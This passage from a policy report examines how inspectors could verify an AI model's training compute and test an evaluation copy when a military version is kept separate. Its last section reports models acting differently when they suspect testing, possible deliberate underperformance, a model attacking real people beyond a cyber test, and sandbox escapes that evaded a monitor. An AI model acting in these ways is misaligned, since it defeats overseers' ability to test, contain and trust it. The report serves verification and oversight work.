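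Figures from different companies also can't be compared yet. OpenAI tests its models on its own unpublished code, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), and Anthropic uses its own. Kaplan says only the trends can be compared. Rival states would need a common test text that no developer had seen, because a company could train its model on a text it had seen. They could run the test on a secure computer and release only whether the model had crossed the limit. They would also have to measure the loss per character, because different models divide text into fragments of different lengths.

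Kaplan would combine several measures, including a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These would reveal more than a single test of the base model but require much more access. A limit on the chip-hours each company spends on reinforcement learning would be a simpler addition, though inspectors would have to distinguish that work from ordinary use.

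The distinction would be especially hard to draw on closed chips. In reinforcement learning, chips spend much of their time running the model to produce answers, which looks much like serving users and needs less communication between groups of chips than the main training run. A defence ministry could take a base model that met the perplexity limit and make it considerably more capable on its classified network. Slower links would probably do less to prevent this than to prevent a large training run.

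## Can inspectors test a separate copy instead of the model in military use?

Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them exactly, so inspectors can test a separate copy, called an evaluation copy, instead of the one the armed forces use. The military copy stays on its classified network, and inspectors never see its queries, its data or any training it receives there.

For Model M, the procedure could work like this:

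1. During the main training run, the company saves a snapshot of the weights several times a day and publishes a fingerprint of each one.
2. On the last day, just before the civilian and military versions separate, the company publishes a cryptographic commitment to the finished base model.
3. The company loads a copy of the base model onto computers at a secure site. The computers calculate its fingerprint, and inspectors compare this with the published one.
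4. Inspectors choose their tests and run them at the site. Only the agreed results leave the building.
5. The company wipes the computers, or both sides seal the copy in storage in case of a later dispute.

The company publishes the commitment before it knows the tests, so it cannot adjust the copy to pass them. But a matching fingerprint proves only that the file has not changed since the commitment was published. The company could have committed to a weaker model that it trained separately, so inspectors also need evidence of where the weights came from.

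### Tracing the copy back to the training run

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes the most influential design for this. Software built into each AI chip would occasionally copy the part of the model in the chip's memory and store a fingerprint of it. The timing would be random, because a developer who knew the schedule could swap in false weights just beforehand. The developer would keep a training transcript containing the training data in the order it was used, the settings, and regular snapshots of the whole model. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and ask the developer for the transcript that explains each fingerprint they found.

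Inspectors can keep this manageable by checking a sample of chips. For the country with 500,000 chips and a limit of 10^26 FLOP, Shavit's formula gives a sample of about 31 chips a month. That would give inspectors a 90 per cent chance of catching a run that reached twice the limit, if each chip saved a snapshot every ten days on average. This applies only to the chips that the state lets inspectors monitor.

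To check that a transcript is genuine, inspectors would rerun parts of the training it records. They would take one snapshot, train it on the data that the developer says came next, and see whether the result matches the following snapshot. They would do this on an isolated group of chips that both sides trust, so the developer would not have to show anyone its data.

A developer might still invent a false history for real weights. The simplest way is to claim that the finished model was the random starting point and that no training took place. To prevent this, Shavit would require developers to generate the starting weights from a short number using a public program, so that inspectors can regenerate them. Developers could also commit to their data and settings before training, when they cannot know what the snapshots will contain. Shavit presents this as a design with unsolved problems.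 Three years later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still listed proofs of this kind as needing research and development.

### Proving what data went in

Repeating a whole training run would take as much computing as the original. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) found a test that takes less. It relies on the fact that a model does unusually well on text it has just seen, an advantage that fades as training continues. Each saved snapshot of the model should therefore predict the most recent training data better than it predicts similar text that the developer held back. If the developer made up a snapshot or trained on something else, this pattern is missing.

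Choi and colleagues checked 1 per cent of the data in this way, using about 1.3 per cent as much compute as training took. For Model M, the same check would take about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 23 days at a site with 5,000 of the same chips.

They tried the method on a small language model, GPT-2, and simulated several ways of cheating. In one, the developer joined the beginning of one training run to the end of another, and the model's memory of earlier data stopped abruptly at the join. In another, the developer secretly trained on extra data. The memory test missed this because inspectors cannot test for data they do not know about, but rerunning the altered segment produced visibly different weights.

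The remaining difficulty is choosing which segments to rerun. Suppose Model M's developer saved ten snapshots a day, 900 in all, and inspectors reran 60 of the 900 segments at random. If the developer had slipped extra data into 45 segments, the inspectors would have a 96 per cent chance of rerunning at least one of them. With only five altered segments, the chance would be 29 per cent. Large additions would leave an unusual jump between snapshots, so inspectors would know where to look. But Choi and colleagues concede that inspectors would miss a modest amount of data added to a few segments.

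Those 60 reruns would also occupy 5,000 chips for 120 days. Saving ten times as many snapshots would cut this to 12 days, because each segment would be shorter. But if each snapshot took up 5 terabytes, the developer would need to store 45,000 terabytes instead of 4,500.

The method has two other gaps that matter more for a model with military uses. It does not detect small changes to the weights that plant a hidden weakness, and it does not apply to reinforcement learning, because the model produces its own training data during training. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, so the proof does not cover a large part of how a modern model acquires its abilities.

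### Reruns that match exactly

Two honest runs of the same training segment usually end with slightly different weights. Chips round their results, so a total depends on the order in which they add the numbers. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one Nvidia chip calculates 0 and another calculates 0.002 from the same inputs. Inspectors therefore have to allow for some difference, and a cheater can try to keep any tampering small enough to fall within that allowance.

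In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) repeated small training runs exactly on three types of Nvidia chip. Their method required the developer to train at higher precision and store its rounding decisions. *Hawkeye* avoids this by working out how each type of chip rounds and imitating that rounding on an ordinary processor. In tests on three generations of Nvidia chips, it reproduced large matrix multiplications, the main operation in training, without error.

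The company Gensyn went further in *OPEN-1B* (2026) by training a model of about a billion weights so that anyone can repeat any training step on ordinary hardware and get exactly the same result. Inspectors would therefore detect even a small amount of undisclosed data if they happened to rerun the step that used it. Gensyn published all its data and snapshots. Model M's developer would not do so, but inspectors could run the same kind of check inside a secure site.

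It is less clear that the developer of a very large model would accept the constraints. *OVIG* (2026) argues that training runs are hard to repeat exactly on systems that companies have tuned for speed. It proposes instead comparing the corrections made to the model at each training step, while allowing for legitimate differences between chips.

The reported amount of work varies widely, partly because the methods prove different things. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) combines quick tests of a model's behaviour with occasional reruns, and reports very little extra work for developers of models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. Verification with *SciCheck* (2026) took 1.7 to 2.3 times as much work as retraining, even though the models had only 300,000 weights. About half of that work was a complete reference run. Rerunning ten segments of one model took 0.38 seconds, compared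 with 24.8 seconds to retrain it.

Inspectors could also use cryptography to test weights they never see. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the developer commits to a model, the auditor chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, and checking the proof took less than half a second. This method could verify the loss figures that OpenAI wants to use as a limit. However, the proof covers the finished model and not the calculations that trained it.

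All these experiments used models far smaller than Model M. The results make it plausible that inspectors could trace an evaluation copy to a declared training run at a tolerable cost, but nobody appears to have done so for a leading model.

### Matching the copy to the public product

Inspectors also need to know that the model they test is related to the one the public uses. If the company had given the public and the ministry the same finished model, a single fingerprint would be enough. The servers that handle customer requests would calculate the fingerprint of the file they had loaded, and inspectors would compare it with the fingerprint of the evaluation copy.

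Model M branches earlier, before post-training, so the public version has different weights and a different fingerprint. The company would have to commit to both the base model and the public version, then prove that its post-training led from one to the other. This would take less work than proving the main run. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a way to link together commitments to the starting weights, the data and the final weights. In *ReplayAudit* (2026), the developer seals the records of a post-training run, and the auditor then repeats randomly chosen steps. In a trial on a model with 7 billion weights, training took about 363 seconds and the audit took 145, or 40 per cent as long. Neither method removes the difficulty with reinforcement learning, which is a large part of post-training.

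A dishonest company could pass this check and then give customers a different model. *IMMACULATE* (2026) addresses the similar problem of a provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model. It demands proof for a small random sample of answers. If the provider cheats on 10 per cent of requests and each check has only a 1 per cent chance of catching a false answer, about 3,000 checks give a 95 per cent chance of exposing it. The number of checks needed does not grow with the size of the service, so the same number would be enough for a product that handles billions of requests a day.

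These links make the evaluation copy more useful than a subscription. Inspectors know that it is the real model, and they can test it without the filters and account checks that surround the public version. None of this involves the ministry's copy.

### A data centre that both sides have checked

The secure site is harder to arrange than the copy. Harack and colleagues propose building a whole data centre that all parties have verified, to serve as the secure computer described earlier. They would combine it with simple measuring devices in ordinary data centres. For Model M, these devices could record fingerprints of what the chips exchanged during training. The verified data centre could then rerun selected segments of the training, compare the results with the fingerprints, and test the evaluation copy.

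Their estimate of five years' serious effort deliberately rests on pessimistic assumptions. Besides the secret military uses, they assume that companies will be able to spread a training run over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms may quickly make a given amount of computing power much more useful. Small sites as well as large ones would then need measuring devices, and inspectors would have to test many more models. A scheme that works under those conditions should also work under easier ones.

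No such centre appears to exist yet. In the meantime, Scher and Thiergart say, more physical access can often make up for missing technology. For example, Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer rerun a segment on its own machines, saving snapshots at much shorter intervals, until the pieces are small enough for inspectors to check themselves. Inspectors could watch this at Model M's data centre, as long as no classified work was going on there.

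Both sides would have to decide how much information may leave the site. A single yes or no is safest for the developer, but it doesn't help inspectors much if a rerun produces a slightly odd result. Baker and colleagues point out that releasing more information would settle more doubts but cause larger leaks. When nuclear inspectors get an ambiguous result, they often have the plant count its material again, which is slow and expensive. AI inspectors could similarly rerun more segments instead of asking to see the data.

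### When the military version changes

An evaluation copy shows what Model M was like when the copy split from the ministry's version. The ministry can change its own version the next day, and there is evidence that at least one ministry would like to do so.

Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that records obtained by The Intercept include a contract amendment in which the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon say the wording never reached the final contract, but the evidence is unclear. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing in the release was marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the amendment was the signed version, then withdrew the statement hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI.

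The request shows what the customer wanted, whatever the final contract contains. Removing refusals takes so little post-training that a ministry in control of the weights might do it without the company. So if inspectors found that their copy of Model M refused to help plan a cyberattack, they still would not know whether the military version would refuse.

This rules out some conclusions but leaves others intact:

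| Claim | Can later military training make it false? |
|---|---|
| The main training run used 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP | No |
| The main run used no forbidden data | No |
| The base model could not do a certain dangerous task at the branching point | No, but the military version may have learned the task since |
| The public version refuses dangerous requests | No, because it is a separate file |
| The military version refuses dangerous requests | Yes |
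| No model in the country can do the dangerous task | Yes |

An agreement on civilian development mostly needs the first four claims. An agreement that included any commitment about how armed forces' models behave would need the fifth, which inspectors could not establish from an evaluation copy.

Inspectors could narrow the gap a little by training the copy at the secure site to refuse less, then measuring what it can do. This would give a rough idea of what any version of Model M could do without its refusals. The ministry's version could be more capable still if the ministry also trained it on classified data or connected it to better tools. The ministry might object to the test, since the result would come close to describing its own model. The company and the inspectors could agree in advance to release only whether the copy had exceeded a fixed danger level.

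### When military work flows back into the next model

The procedure assumes that weights and data travel only from the company to the ministry, but in practice the relationship is closer. According to The Intercept, the prototypes that four companies built for the Pentagon under the 2025 contracts became the basis of its AI tools on classified networks. Company engineers also work closely with the armed forces, and what they learn there could influence Model N, the company's next base model.

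This could happen in several ways. The company might start Model N from the military version's weights instead of random ones. It might train Model N on classified documents, or on answers the military version generated. Or the company's engineers might remember which methods worked.

Flow back gives the government a reason to call Model N's main training run secret, and it also creates a way around the limit on training compute. Suppose the ministry spent 5 × 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning in its closed data centre, and the company then trained Model N on the improved model's answers. The company could truthfully declare a training run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP, below a limit of 10^26, even though the total compute used to produce Model N was 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

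The methods above suggest a three-part rule. The company would generate Model N's starting weights from a public random number, which would stop it from starting with the military version. It would commit to its training data and rerun random segments of the training for inspectors, which would expose much of any undeclared data. It would use text written by an AI model only if it had published a commitment to that model and opened the model to inspection.

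Inspectors could check the last part by asking the company to regenerate some of the text. If the company had kept the prompts and the random numbers used to choose each word, the declared model should produce the same text again. *Hawkeye* aims at this kind of check, since it reproduces a finished model's calculations as well as those of training. If a retrained military version had written the text, the declared model's output would soon differ from it, because the two models have different weights. If 2 per cent of the model-written text came from the military version, inspectors who regenerated 150 randomly chosen passages would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one such passage. Text from an unaltered military version would pass the check, but that version would have learned nothing from military training that its text could transmit.

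Classified documents are harder to find. Liu and Sharma's method can determine exactly whether a particular item was in the training data. The ministry could supply fingerprints of sensitive documents to the secure computer, which would report only whether any had been used. The ministry has reason to cooperate because it would not want its secrets in a public model. But a fingerprint identifies only an exact copy, so rewording a document would defeat the check.

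No test can detect what military knowledge engineers remember. But an agreement could bar a government from citing that knowledge as a reason to close a declared civilian run to inspectors, even if the company had let it influence the run. Companies would then have to decide before training whether using the knowledge was worth the loss of secrecy.

### Does a model behave differently under test?

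Even if inspectors have the right copy of the model, it may behave differently in a test than in use. The UK's AI Security Institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* on 2 December 2026. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 per cent of runs, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

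A model can consider that it is being tested without acting on it, and the 96 per cent figure comes from a single test of one model. But AISI also found that models sometimes change their behaviour depending on whether someone is monitoring them. A secure site would probably make this worse, because it has no real customers, no internet connection and little of the untidy material that a model meets in ordinary work, while the military version works with real intelligence and orders. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could pass every inspection and still act differently on a classified network.

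Inspectors sometimes try to learn what a model is doing from the reasoning it writes down before it answers, but this is becoming less reliable too. AISI found that, without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could do this only with problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than they expected.

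How much this matters depends on what inspectors want to know. It doesn't affect their estimate of the size of the training run, which comes from records and reruns. It has some effect on tests of ability, because a model might deliberately do badly. Inspectors who hold the weights can check for this by briefly training the copy on the task and seeing whether its score jumps. They can also test earlier snapshots, since an ability that grew steadily and then vanished near the end of training would be suspicious. Measuring how well the base model predicts unseen text should be safer still, because it gives the model no task to refuse or fail on purpose.

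Using a separate copy weakens tests of good behaviour most. AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) helps in interpreting these tests. It used simulations to recreate the July incident, in which Mythos 5 went beyond a cyber test and attacked real people. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the exercise, but its reasons were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

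Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to believe that the scenario isn't real. If Model M behaves badly at the secure site, its developer should not be able to dismiss the result as play-acting. Inspectors learn much less if the model behaves well. An agreement could let a failed behaviour test delay a model's release, without letting a pass excuse the developer from any other check.

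The site must also be able to contain the model. 凤凰网 reports that in AISI's simulation of a weakly protected sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach), Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45 per cent of the runs in which it tried. The rate for earlier models was below 15 per cent. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 per cent of all runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of them overall. The monitor had access only to the model's actions, and it caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. Inspectors who plan to remove Model M's refusals should expect more escape attempts, so they would need to physically cut the site's network connections rather than rely on software to contain the model.
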